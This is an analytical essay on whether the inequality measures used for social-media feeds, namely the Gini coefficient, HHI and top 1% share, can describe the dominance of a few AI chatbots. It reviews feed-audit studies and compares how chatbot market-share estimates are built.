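# Concentration of visibility on social media as a model for the influence of a few AI systems

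## The comparison between social-media accounts and AI systems

Millions of accounts publish on a large social-media platform, but a small fraction of what they publish draws most of the engagement. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (Di Marco, Bonetti et al., 2025) traces this pattern across Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. People have also begun to ask AI systems about news, health and politics. Here, "AI systems" means deployed products that answer questions, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, not the models behind them or the companies that run them. Only a few such systems have large audiences. Is the dominance of a few AI systems in machine-given answers the same phenomenon as the dominance of a few accounts in feeds, and can the same measures describe both?

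*Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) groups chatbots with search engines and social media as platforms controlled by three or four companies. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) extends the measurement of media concentration to the news outlets that seven AI systems cite. Others doubt the comparison with social media. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, likens chatbots to the three American television networks of the 1960s, and John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, in a passage reproduced in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), places them closer to broadcasting than to TikTok. Both writers disagree with Abiri about what kind of medium a chatbot is, but do not dispute that there are few of them.

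### How a feed distributes exposure

A ranked feed is a list of posts that software assembles for a person when they open the app. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compared the feeds of Facebook, TikTok, X, Reddit and YouTube and found the same three stages in each. First, the software selects anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of candidate posts from accounts the person follows, accounts their friends have interacted with, and strangers. A ranking model then scores each candidate. Finally, the software arranges the feed mostly by score, adjusting for variety and inserting advertisements between posts.

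The scoring step is easiest to see in the code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed. For each candidate post a model predicts how likely this particular reader is to like it, reply to it, repost it, block its author and so on through some fifteen actions. The score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. In an example with invented weights, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A post with a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.10. A second post with an 8% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a block scores 0.08 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.03. Although the second post is more likely to be liked, it appears lower in the list, perhaps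 too low for the reader to scroll to it.

An exposure is one occasion on which a person is shown, or is likely to have seen, a piece of content or an answer. Each exposure to a post also counts as one for the account behind it. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) uses "recommendation volume" for the number of times a post or its creator turns up in users' feeds. An account's total accumulates from millions of separate rankings, without anyone at the platform needing to set it. A post's ranking can depend on the author's past as well as the text, as Wang and Singhal (2026) found for identical posts on Bluesky in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*. X's code lowers the score of an author who would otherwise appear repeatedly in one reader's feed. This limits an account's exposure to any one person, but the same account can still appear once in everybody's feed.

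### What happens when a person asks an AI system

A person who types a question into ChatGPT gets a written answer instead of a ranked list of results. The model stores a great deal of information in its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, and many systems also search the web and summarise what they find. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) write in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that how a model weighs conflicting sources remains largely opaque. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) observe in *AI as Part of Self* that searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation used to be separate steps but can now happen in a single interface.

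On a social platform, accounts write the posts and the platform selects which ones to show. An AI system both selects the material and words the answer, so it is unclear whether to compare it to a popular account or to the feed. If it is like an account, the relevant measure is each system's share of all answers given. If it is like the feed, the relevant measure is how often each newspaper or website appears in the answers, which *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* counts for seven systems. Both measures are legitimate, but a high figure on one does not imply a high figure on the other. A single dominant system could cite thousands of outlets evenly, and ten equally used systems could all cite the same two.

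AI systems also differ from social-media accounts in that they normally answer a question somebody chose to ask, whereas a post appears in a feed whether or not the reader wanted anything on its subject.

### Visibility, belief and control

People who talk about "dominance" tend to conflate how often people encounter a source, whether they believe it, and who controls its content. For example, a newsreader can read a script someone else wrote and still have an enormous audience that trusts them.

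Research on feeds mostly counts how often people see a source, because platforms and researchers can log appearances. Belief is harder to observe. Gutoreva and colleagues describe trust in a piece of information as a composite of judgements about the speaker's expertise, benevolence and integrity and, online, cues such as a polished design or a high rank. Matthews concedes that people who ask a chatbot to settle a dispute need not defer to its reply, just as people who watch Instagram videos need not accept their claims. In both cases he expects only an average push in some direction. A source's epistemic influence is its effect on what people believe or decide, and this can easily differ from its visibility. For example, if a source has 60 exposures and one in a hundred changes a mind, the expected number of changed minds is 0.6. If another source has only 5 exposures but one in five changes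 a mind, the expected number is 1.

An account holder decides what a post contains, but the platform decides how widely it spreads. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper cites leaked TikTok documents on "heating", the practice of staff pushing a chosen video into feeds until it reaches a set number of views. A company that runs an AI system holds something like both powers, since it trains or licenses the model and also operates the product. These powers do not guarantee that the system will give the answers the company wants. Matthews describes how X users asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, about a fatal shooting by an immigration agent in Minneapolis, and how its replies contradicted the version that many of X's conservative users preferred. He takes the episode as a sign that models converge on similar answers whoever owns them. But one episode cannot show what an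 owner determined to change the answers could achieve.

### The measures, on a case of five sources

Suppose that 20 villagers see a total of 100 news items in a day, and that five sources account for 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 of those exposures. A source's share is its percentage of all exposures, though shares can also be computed for users or minutes. Its reach is the percentage of people who see it at least once in the period. A source with five exposures has a 5% share, but its reach is 25% if five villagers each saw it once and 5% if one villager saw it five times. Shares sum to 100%, but reach figures need not, because one villager may see several sources.

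The Lorenz curve shows how unevenly exposure is distributed among sources. It plots the running total of exposure, with sources ordered from least to most exposed. In the village, the bottom fifth of sources (one source) holds 5% of exposure, the bottom two fifths 10%, three fifths 20%, four fifths 40%, and all five sources 100%. If every source had equal exposure, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The further it falls below that diagonal, the greater the inequality.

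The Gini coefficient measures how far the curve sags below the diagonal. It is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal, and it runs from 0 when all units are equal towards 1 when one unit holds everything. The area under the diagonal is 0.5 and the area under the village's curve is 0.25, so the village's Gini coefficient is (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.50.

Feed researchers also report the top 1% share, which is the percentage of all exposure that goes to the most exposed 1% of units. This measure suits a platform with a million accounts, where the top 1% is ten thousand accounts. With five sources, 1% is a twentieth of a source, so the nearest equivalent is the share of the top fifth, or one source, which is 60%.

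Competition authorities work with smaller numbers of firms, and they use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

60² + 20² + 10² + 5² + 5² = 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 25 + 25 = 4,150

The index ranges from near 0, for a very large number of tiny sources, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring the shares gives large sources most of the weight, and here the largest source accounts for 87% of the index. The index can also be read as a probability. If two of the day's exposures are picked at random, with replacement, the chance that both came from the same source is 4,150 / 10,000, or 41.5%.

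Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number, which is the number of equal-sized sources that would produce the same concentration. The village has five sources, but its effective number is 10,000 / 4,150, or about 2.4. Three television networks with equal audiences, roughly the arrangement Matthews has in mind, would have an HHI of 3,333 and an effective number of 3.

A power law is a different sort of thing from these indices, since it is a claim about the shape of a whole distribution. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, define it as a distribution in which the probability of a value x is proportional to x^(−α), where the exponent α usually lies between 2 and 3. The chance of a value of at least x then falls as a fixed power of x:

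Pr(X ≥ x) = (x / m)^(−(α − 1))

Here m is the minimum value above which the law applies. Few real quantities follow a power law down to their smallest values, so in practice the claim concerns the tail, the accounts with the most exposure. With α = 2.5, about one account in 32 has at least ten times the minimum exposure, and one in 1,000 has at least a hundred times. Human height varies much less, with even the most extreme adults differing from the average by only about a factor of two.

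Concentration depends strongly on the exponent α. The formula implies that, among accounts above the minimum, the top 1% hold about 22% of the exposure when α is 2.5 and about 66% when α is 2.1.

### What the comparison takes for granted

Applying these measures to AI systems relies on five assumptions. Each is at least roughly reasonable for accounts on a large platform but open to question for AI systems.

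1. There are many units. The Gini coefficient, the top 1% share and the power law all describe populations, and a handful of systems is hardly a population. A power law with α = 2.5 has a Gini coefficient of 0.50, exactly the figure for the village. But among a million accounts that follow such a law, even the largest would usually hold less than 1% of exposure, while the village's largest source holds 60%.

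2. Each unit carries one message. Everyone who sees a given post sees the same words, whereas an AI system writes a new answer each time. Matthews thinks the answers are much the same for everyone until a user supplies a lot of context; Marchal and colleagues expect systems with better memory to tailor them far more closely to each user. If the village's biggest source in effect gave three different messages to three equal audiences, the HHI across messages would fall from 4,150 to 1,750 and the effective number would rise to 5.7.

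3. The units are independent of one another. The indices treat two sources as two voices. Marchal and colleagues warn that systems whose developers train them on overlapping data, for similar objectives, may converge in their behaviour. If the village's two largest sources always carried the same message, they would count as one source with 80%, for an HHI of 6,550 and an effective number of 1.5. Tailored answers and converging systems therefore push the true figure in opposite directions, and a table of market shares cannot reveal which effect is larger.

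4. Exposure stands in for influence. A count gives the same weight to an answer that someone acts on and a post that someone scrolls past. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) gives a reason for caution in reading high exposure as high influence: it predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news even with widespread AI use, and that durable change in public opinion at scale will remain difficult.

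5. The speaker is known. A post carries the name of an account, and readers can discount an account they distrust. Gutoreva and colleagues call this tracking of where a claim came from "source monitoring", and they regard it as central to how people judge credibility. An AI answer may blend a newspaper's reporting with patterns from training data and with instructions from the company, often without marking which is which. The same exposure could then count towards the newspaper, the system or the company, and the measured concentration would depend on that choice.

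## How the concentration of feed exposure has been measured

Outsiders have difficulty counting exposures because only the platform has a record of what it showed each reader. They also cannot calculate the numbers from the ranking software. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release of X's feed code backwards from the finished timeline. They found 13 places where the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out of the release. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, more so since X added its language model Grok to the process. The code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the reader does not follow by 0.75, but X can override this default in production, so the value in use may differ.

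Researchers have therefore counted exposure in other ways: from a platform's internal logs, from the feeds of real volunteers, and from automated test accounts.

### Twitter's own logs

The largest count comes from a team at Twitter (now X). In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022) took everyone who tweeted in August 2021 and counted the impressions, profile clicks, likes, retweets, replies and quote tweets that each author's tweets received that month. Twitter logged an impression whenever at least half of a tweet was visible for at least 500 milliseconds, which is long enough to notice a tweet but not to read a long one.

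The dataset included more than 100 million authors, each with at least one follower and at least one tweet that Twitter had selected for somebody's timeline. It included authors whose tweets then drew no impressions, or no likes, with a count of zero.

For all six kinds of attention, the Gini coefficient was above 0.95 and the top 1% of authors held more than 70% of the total. The average author in the top 1% therefore received more than 230 times as much as the average author in the other 99%. But the top 1% is a million people, so a Gini coefficient this high does not imply that any single account has a large share.

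Quote tweets were the most unevenly spread and profile clicks the least. More authors had at least one impression than had at least one of anything else measured. An author at the 20th percentile had some impressions but no likes, retweets or replies. Outside researchers can often see likes but not impressions, so if they count only likes, they miss many authors who had an audience.

Lazovich and colleagues also split impressions by how a tweet reached the reader. Impressions were most evenly spread for tweets from accounts the reader followed, and less so for recommendations from outside the reader's network. Their explanation is that impressions from followers should grow roughly in line with the number of followers. When Twitter displays a tweet because somebody's friend liked it, however, each new follower can also expose the tweet to their own followers, so impressions can grow faster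 than the follower count. The difference between the routes was largest among authors with few followers, a small fraction of whom got most of the out-of-network exposure. It almost disappeared among authors with very large followings. The team left for later work the question of how much of this came from the algorithm and how much from the shape of the network.

### Why the top 1% share scored best

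The main purpose of the Twitter study was to find out which inequality measure a company could use in practice. The team took seven measures from the economics of income and rated them on eight criteria. All seven met the criterion of scale invariance, which means that doubling everyone's impressions leaves the measure unchanged. The ratings on the other criteria were as follows.

| Measure | Same meaning for any population size | Can focus on a chosen part of the distribution | Computable from subgroups | Refers to numbers of people | Ease of interpretation | Stability | Spread between distributions |
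|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | yes | no | yes | no | low | high | medium |
| Atkinson index | yes | yes | yes | no | low | high | medium |
| Top X% share | yes | yes | no | yes | high | high | high |
| Percentile ratio | yes | yes | no | yes | medium | low | medium |
| Share ratio | yes | yes | no | yes | medium | low | medium |
| Bottom share equal to top X% | no | yes | no | yes | medium | high | low |
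| Point of equal shares | no | no | no | yes | high | high | low |

The Atkinson index resembles the Gini coefficient but has a parameter that sets how much weight the bottom of the distribution gets. A percentile ratio divides, for example, the impressions of the author at the 80th percentile by those of the author at the 20th, and a share ratio does the same with the combined totals of the top and bottom fifths. Both ratios failed on Twitter's data because the bottom fifth had no likes, which made the denominator zero. The last two measures give the percentage of authors, counted from the bottom, whose combined total equals that of a chosen top group, here the top 10%, or that of everyone above them. On Twitter, these percentages were all so close to 100% that the team had to plot them on an inverted logarithmic scale to tell them apart.

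The top X% share failed only the subgroup criterion. A person in the top 1% of a small group may be near the bottom of the whole population, so nobody can combine the groups' top shares into an overall one. The Gini coefficient passed this criterion only on a generous reading, because it splits exactly into parts within and between groups only when the groups' ranges do not overlap. The top share is also easier to interpret. A reader can picture 1% of authors holding 80% of impressions, while a rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.95 to 0.97 has no such concrete meaning. The top share also has more room to vary, since Gini coefficients that all exceed 0.95 can differ only within the last twentieth of the scale.

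Lazovich and colleagues acknowledge that they based these ratings on extremely skewed data from one platform. The ratios would work much better on data where few authors have a count of zero.

### The same readers with and without the algorithm

The Twitter logs show how uneven exposure was but not how much the ranking contributed. If half of all users follow the same celebrity, exposure will be concentrated even when the feed lists posts in order of time. Twitter could test the ranking's effect directly because it could assign users to feeds on a scale that nobody outside the company can. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022) reports a long-running randomised experiment in which the company kept nearly 2 million daily active accounts on a reverse-chronological feed, with the newest posts first.

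Outsiders can compare a person's algorithmic feed with their chronological feed. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, using data that Smitha Milli and colleagues had collected from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the platform. The data contain both feeds for each participant at the same moment. About 77% of the participants leaned left, so Efstratiou and colleagues paired each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a left-leaning one of similar age, education, income, race, gender and reason for using Twitter, which gave a balanced sample of 376.

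They then linked a participant to an account if the account appeared in that participant's feed at least once, so an account's number of links shows how many participants it reached, not how often it was seen. They summarised the network with a measure called centralization. To calculate it, they subtracted each account's number of links from that of the most-linked account, added up the differences, and divided the total by the largest value it could have. The result is 0 if all accounts reach the same number of participants and approaches 1 if one account reaches everyone while the rest reach hardly anyone.

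| Balanced sample of 376 participants | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct accounts | 22,900 | 11,800 |
| Participant–account links | 31,900 | 17,700 |
| Centralization | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Participants who saw Musk's account | 94 (25%) | 179 (48%) |
| Participants who saw the US president's account | 74 (20%) | 68 (18%) |
| Musk's share of all links | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Centralization almost doubled, and Efstratiou and colleagues say Musk's account is probably the main reason. Their table supports this. The average account reached only about one and a half participants in either feed, so the gap between the top account and the rest is almost as large as the top account's reach. Centralization is therefore close to that reach, which was 25% in one feed and 48% in the other. Without Musk's account, the same calculation gives about 0.19 for the chronological feed and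 0.18 for the algorithmic one, so the near-doubling comes from one account and doesn't show a general narrowing of what people saw.

The fall in the number of distinct accounts also needs careful interpretation because the algorithmic feeds in the sample contained fewer posts. The number of links fell by 45%, almost as much as the number of accounts.

Musk's account appeared in nearly half of the algorithmic feeds but held about 1% of the links, so an account's reach can be far larger than its share of links.

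### Which accounts gained

Apart from Musk's, the accounts that gained most from the algorithm belonged mainly to political provocateurs and entertainers. The hodgetwins account, run by a pair of conservative comedians, reached 39 more participants in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. News organisations reached fewer participants in the algorithmic feed, with the Associated Press losing 40 and *The New York Times* 33. The satirical site *The Onion* lost 43, more than any other account.

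Efstratiou and colleagues used a regression to test what predicted the change in an account's reach between the two feeds, covering 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed. The strongest predictor was whether Musk had replied to or retweeted the account since taking over the company. Such an interaction was associated with reaching an average of 1.5 more participants out of 376, or about four per thousand users. Accounts that posted a higher proportion of agitating tweets, which stir up conflict, also gained reach. Accounts lost reach if they posted more about politics, linked more often to outside websites, leaned left, or had the older kind of verification that Twitter gave to businesses and governments. Neither paying for a Twitter Blue badge nor the number of followers made a detectable difference.

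Right-leaning accounts gained from the algorithm in a simple comparison, but this advantage disappeared once the regression controlled for Musk's interactions, posting style and verification. These accounts posted more agitating material, and Musk interacted with them about twice as often as expected by chance.

These are correlations, and the predictors together explain about a quarter of the variation in gains. Musk may have replied to accounts because they were already prominent in his own feed, in which case his attention would be partly a result of their algorithmic reach. A language model assigned the label "agitating", and its labels matched one researcher's only moderately well on a test set of 200 tweets.

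Paired feeds also differ in more than the order of their posts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), which had automated accounts browse both of X's feeds, notes that the algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, while the chronological feed does not. A comparison therefore captures everything that changes when a person switches feeds, not only the ranking. Behaviour in one feed may also alter what the platform shows in the other.

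### Test accounts and the weight of a rank

Real participants' histories make it hard to tell what a given kind of user would see, so Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, created 120 accounts on X. Thirty followed left-leaning media and politicians, thirty right-leaning ones, thirty a balanced mix, and thirty nobody. The accounts never liked, clicked or replied. A program recorded the first 500 to 700 posts in each account's "For You" timeline four times a day from 2 October to 19 November 2024, a period that included the US presidential election. The final dataset contained 9.79 million tweets.

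A program can record the 500th post in a timeline, but few people would scroll that far. Ye and colleagues therefore gave each appearance a weight, p, that stands for the chance that a real user would see a post at that rank. An account's exposure in a test account's timelines is

exposure per 1,000 tweets = (1,000 / N) × Σ p

where N is the number of tweets collected for that test account and the sum runs over every appearance of the author in question. The weight declines exponentially with the rank r. For a timeline of 500 posts it is

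p(r) = 1.009 × e^(−0.0120r)

A post's weight is almost 1 at the top of the timeline and halves about every 58 places. If an author has posts at ranks 1, 100 and 250 of a single 500-post timeline, the weights are 1.00, 0.30 and 0.05. They add up to 1.35, which gives the author an exposure of 2.7 per 1,000. Another author with posts at ranks 300, 350 and 400 has an exposure of 0.1 per 1,000. Counting the posts without weights would give both authors 6 per 1,000.

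Ye and colleagues guessed how quickly attention declines down a timeline. They chose a rate that gives the top 20% of the timeline 70% of the attention, because earlier research on TikTok and YouTube had found that the most popular 20% of an account's videos get more than 70% of its views. That finding doesn't measure how far people scroll. Other researchers use much steeper weights. Wang and Singhal's study of Bluesky mainly used 1/r, which gives a post at rank 10 a weight of 0.10, compared with 0.89 under Ye and colleagues' formula.

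For each test account, Ye and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient across the accounts that X recommended to it. The average was above 0.45. Exposure was most unequal for right-leaning test accounts and least unequal for those that followed nobody, perhaps because X had no information about their preferences. Ye and colleagues consider their result similar to the 0.6 to 0.7 that earlier research found for tweets from accounts a user follows, but the comparison is rough.

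One reason is that rank weights themselves create inequality. If 500 different authors each had one post in a 500-post timeline, a plain count would give a Gini coefficient of 0, but weighting by rank would give 0.67. Averaging over many timelines reduces this effect for authors who appear repeatedly at different ranks, but not for those who appear only once.

### How 0.95 and 0.45 can both be right

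The test-account figures for X in 2024 are much less concentrated than the log figures for Twitter in 2021, but they do not show that concentration fell, because the two studies measured inequality among different sets of authors. Ye and colleagues included an author only if X had recommended that author to the test account in question. The Twitter logs covered everyone with a follower and a tweet selected for display, including people whom hardly anyone saw.

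The effect of adding unseen accounts is easy to calculate. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* reports the share of accounts that receive at least one recommendation as a separate measure, called coverage. If C is the coverage and G the Gini coefficient among the accounts that did appear, the Gini coefficient for the whole population is

1 − C × (1 − G)

Counting accounts that never appeared in a timeline raises the Gini coefficient, even though the timeline itself is unchanged. For example, G, the coefficient among accounts that did appear, might be 0.45. If ten accounts that never appeared are added for every one that did, then C, the share of accounts that appeared, is 1/11, and the Gini coefficient rises to 1 − 0.55/11 = 0.95.

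However, accounts with no exposure cannot fully explain the inequality. Fewer than a fifth of authors in Twitter's data had no impressions, and removing a fifth of the authors, all with zero impressions, would lower a Gini coefficient of 0.95 only to about 0.94. Most of the inequality must be among authors who were seen, including a great many seen by very few people. A single test account would never come across most of these rarely seen authors.

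Pooling many people's timelines can also create inequality that no individual timeline contains. For example, 1,000 readers might each see ten accounts equally often, five that everyone sees and five that only that reader sees. Every timeline then has a Gini coefficient of 0. Across the platform, five accounts have 1,000 exposures each and 5,000 have one each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.50.

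Pooling timelines can also lower measured concentration. If one reader sees account A eight times and account B twice, and another sees A twice and B eight times, each timeline has a Gini coefficient of 0.30, but the combined coefficient is zero because both accounts are seen ten times. Something like this may happen between political camps on X. Compared with Ye and colleagues' balanced test accounts, their left-leaning accounts saw less of Musk and more of the Trump critic Ron Filipkowski, while their right-leaning accounts saw more of conservative commentators. Converting a per-timeline figure into a platform-wide one requires knowing how much people's timelines overlap.

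The Gini coefficient is also sensitive to which accounts at the top of the distribution are included. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found a coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes received on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. The top 1% of accounts had 97% of the upvotes. Excluding the 16 most upvoted accounts, 0.1% of all accounts, lowered the coefficient to 0.837.

### Newer figures for TikTok, YouTube, Bluesky and X

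No outside researcher has repeated the Twitter count on another platform, but some have found ways to estimate platform-wide totals. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) call the lack of these totals a "denominator problem" in *TubeStats and TokStats*. A study may find that videos on some topic have a billion views, but without a total nobody can say whether that is a lot. They address this by generating video addresses at random, keeping those that lead to a real video, and treating the result as a random sample of the platform's videos.

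On YouTube, this method shows that most videos get little attention. A video with 150 views is more popular than about two thirds of all videos. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) describes an earlier sample in which sixteen videos had more than half of its views and about 5% of videos had none. Random samples are reliable for the middle of such a distribution but much less so for the top, because when so few videos hold half the views, drawing one or two more hits by chance would change the top share considerably.

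Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) avoided sampling error in *Just Another Hour on TikTok* by collecting nearly every post from a single hour in April 2024. They worked out how TikTok numbers its posts and retrieved more than 99% of those still available, about 5.2 million videos from 3.7 million users. The mean was 2,533 views per video, but the most common value was around 100. A gap this wide means that a minority of videos held most of the views. The study does not report a top 1% share, and because it counts views per video over one hour of uploads, it is a weak measure of how much attention an account accumulates over a month.

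View counts on TikTok also reflect both what the algorithm recommends and what audiences choose to watch. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) recorded hourly play counts for 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts, but concluded that separating the two would require the platform's own logs.

*The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) found that the Gini coefficient of followers on Bluesky climbed steeply as new users arrived after the 2024 US election, even though the platform lets anyone publish a ranking algorithm, which might be expected to spread attention more widely. Follower counts measure only potential exposure, since a follower may never see a given post. Wang and Singhal measured exposure more directly by recording the top 50 posts of 1,366 Bluesky feeds about every ten minutes. They compared posts with identical text that different authors published within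 two hours of each other. In 33% of these sets, one copy made the top 50 and another did not. When a feed had listed one author before but had never listed the other during the study, the newcomer usually ranked lower, including in 74% of cases where the newcomer had more followers. Most of the feeds' algorithms are secret, so other differences between the authors could explain part of this gap.

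The most recent evidence for X is about interactions, which *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) found to be highly concentrated whatever the topic of discussion. Across the platforms the paper covered, concentration was mostly stable over time, though it increased in several datasets. The paper calculated the Gini coefficient on logarithms of the counts, which shrinks the largest values, so its figures are not comparable with the 0.95 from Twitter's logs.

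## Deciding what counts as an AI system's share

Twitter's researchers could calculate shares from the company's own logs, but outsiders have no such record for AI systems. Research firms estimate usage from panels of internet users and from app data, and their estimates of ChatGPT's share in 2026 range from about 45% to more than 81%. Most of that range comes from three choices: which unit to assign the share to, which event to count as use, and which total to divide by.

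### Products, versions, developers and underlying models

Nearly all published figures use the product as the unit, because apps and web addresses can be identified in panel data. But this unit can change when a company moves or merges its products. In September 2026 Microsoft began moving its Copilot chatbot to a new web address. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's summary of traffic estimates, shows that visits to the old address fell 52% in October, while total visits to the two addresses stayed level. Microsoft had also merged its consumer Copilot app into its enterprise one during August, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), so any data series for the consumer app ends there.

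A model version is a better unit for finding out whether two users got their answers from the same source. But versions change quickly. Anthropic released three Claude models between 22 September and 7 October 2026, and Momentic notes that the traffic data doesn't show which of them a visit went to.

The developer is the natural unit for questions about corporate power. eMarketer's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* lists the products into which large companies have built their assistants. Google has put Gemini into Search, Gmail, Docs, Android and Chrome, and Meta has put Meta AI into Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and its glasses. A count of visits to Gemini's website misses most of these products, whereas a count by developer should include them all.

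The fourth option is to group products by the model underneath, and a deal between Apple and Google shows how much this can matter. The two companies announced in a joint statement that the next generation of Apple's own models would be based on Gemini and would help power a more personalised Siri (Google, 2026). Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, discussed the collaboration with reporters in June (Miller, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, 2026). The overhauled Siri reached the public on 14 September with the release of iOS 27 (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026).

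Counting by product or by underlying model can change which AI system has the largest share. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* gives estimates for May 2026 of 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, out of a total of about 2.4 billion. If the new Siri added 500 million users, a figure invented for this example, ChatGPT would lead the count by product with 38%, followed by Gemini with 23% and Siri with 17%. A count by underlying model would add Siri's users to Gemini's, which would put the Gemini family first with 40% and ChatGPT second.

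Grouping by model also has a problem, because products with a common base might share many errors and still answer a political question differently. Apple's models are "based on" Gemini, which leaves room for Apple to train and instruct them differently, and Apple runs them on its own devices and servers. The product is therefore the best starting point for a comparison with social-media accounts, since people knowingly open a product. Where a licensing deal is public, a count by underlying model is also worth reporting.

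### Users, visits, sessions and minutes

The closest equivalent to an exposure on social media is an answer that somebody receives from an AI system. *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, cites a rough total for ChatGPT of 2.5 billion prompts a day as of October 2025. But Graphite found no reliable prompt data for comparing services, so it used sessions instead. Other firms count users, visits or minutes.

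A monthly user is a person who used the product at least once in the month. Someone who asked one question counts as much as someone who asked a thousand, so this measure is close to reach. Under the definition Graphite uses, a website visit begins when someone loads a page and ends after 30 minutes without activity, or at midnight. An app session lasts while the app is open and in use, with no 30-minute rule. A person who checks an app four times in twenty minutes could therefore generate four sessions, while the same behaviour on a website would count as one visit. Minutes measure how long people stay, but don't distinguish time spent waiting for a reply from time spent reading it.

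The best-known user figures come from Sensor Tower (2026), a research firm whose "True Audience" measure counts unique users across websites and mobile apps. eMarketer reports Sensor Tower's shares for May. Visit figures mostly come from another firm, Similarweb, as reported by Momentic and The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*. The session figure is Graphite's newest estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). All the figures are worldwide.

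| What the estimate counts | Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, websites and apps | May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website visits | February | 61.7% | 24.4% | 3.3% |
| Website visits, seven services | October | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Website and app sessions, six services | September | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |

The figures come from different months, and Claude in particular grew quickly after February. But ChatGPT's share of website visits stayed between 53% and 58% from May to October, so timing cannot explain a gap between 46% and 81%.

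Sensor Tower also reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek together accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. Claude, which ranked third by users in May, was not among the three. A combined figure like this is hard to use, because 90% could mean three products with 30% each or one with 80% and two with 5% each.

### Why the estimates disagree

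Apps account for much of the difference between 57% and 81%. Both figures rest on Similarweb data, so we can roughly estimate the apps' contribution. In September 2026 the six services in Graphite's count had about 10.2 billion website visits, of which ChatGPT had 5.9 billion, or 58%. Graphite's total for websites and apps together was about 76 billion sessions, including 61.35 billion for ChatGPT. Subtracting the website visits leaves some 65 billion app sessions, and ChatGPT had about 85% of them. Because there were more than six app sessions for every website visit, ChatGPT's combined share is close to its app share.

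ChatGPT does not dominate every count of apps. Fortune (2026) reported that Apptopia, which tracks mobile apps, put ChatGPT's share at 45.3% in January, Gemini's at 25.2% and Grok's at 15.2%. Apptopia's more recent shares are of daily users in the United States, and a count of users does not measure how often each person comes back. If ten people each open ChatGPT nine times a day and Gemini once, each product has half of the users, but ChatGPT has 90% of the sessions.

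Time spent has a similar effect. People spend about 215 minutes a month with ChatGPT, 120 with Claude and 100 with Gemini, according to *State of AI 2026*, a Sensor Tower blog post (Huang, 2026). Multiplying these averages by the May user counts gives a rough split of minutes among the three.

| | Monthly users | Share of users | Minutes per user | Share of minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1,100 million | 55% | 215 | 71% |
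| Gemini | 662 million | 33% | 100 | 20% |
| Claude | 245 million | 12% | 120 | 9% |

The averages and the user counts may not cover the same devices or the same month, so the last column is only an approximation. The direction is probably right, though, because ChatGPT has both the most users and the most time per user. Counting minutes can also miss a change in use. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that models which reason at length before answering tend to produce longer responses, so people can receive more text in the same number of sessions.

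People who use several systems (multi-homing) complicate any count of users. Suppose that 80 people in a town of 100 use ChatGPT and 40 use Gemini, including 20 who use both. ChatGPT reaches 80% of the town, but its share is 67% if an analyst adds the two audiences to get 120 "users". Sensor Tower seems to calculate share this second way. Dividing each product's users by its share gives about 2.4 billion for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude alike, which is most likely the sum of all the products' audiences rather than the number of distinct people. ChatGPT's 46% share therefore doesn't mean that only 46% of chatbot users use it.

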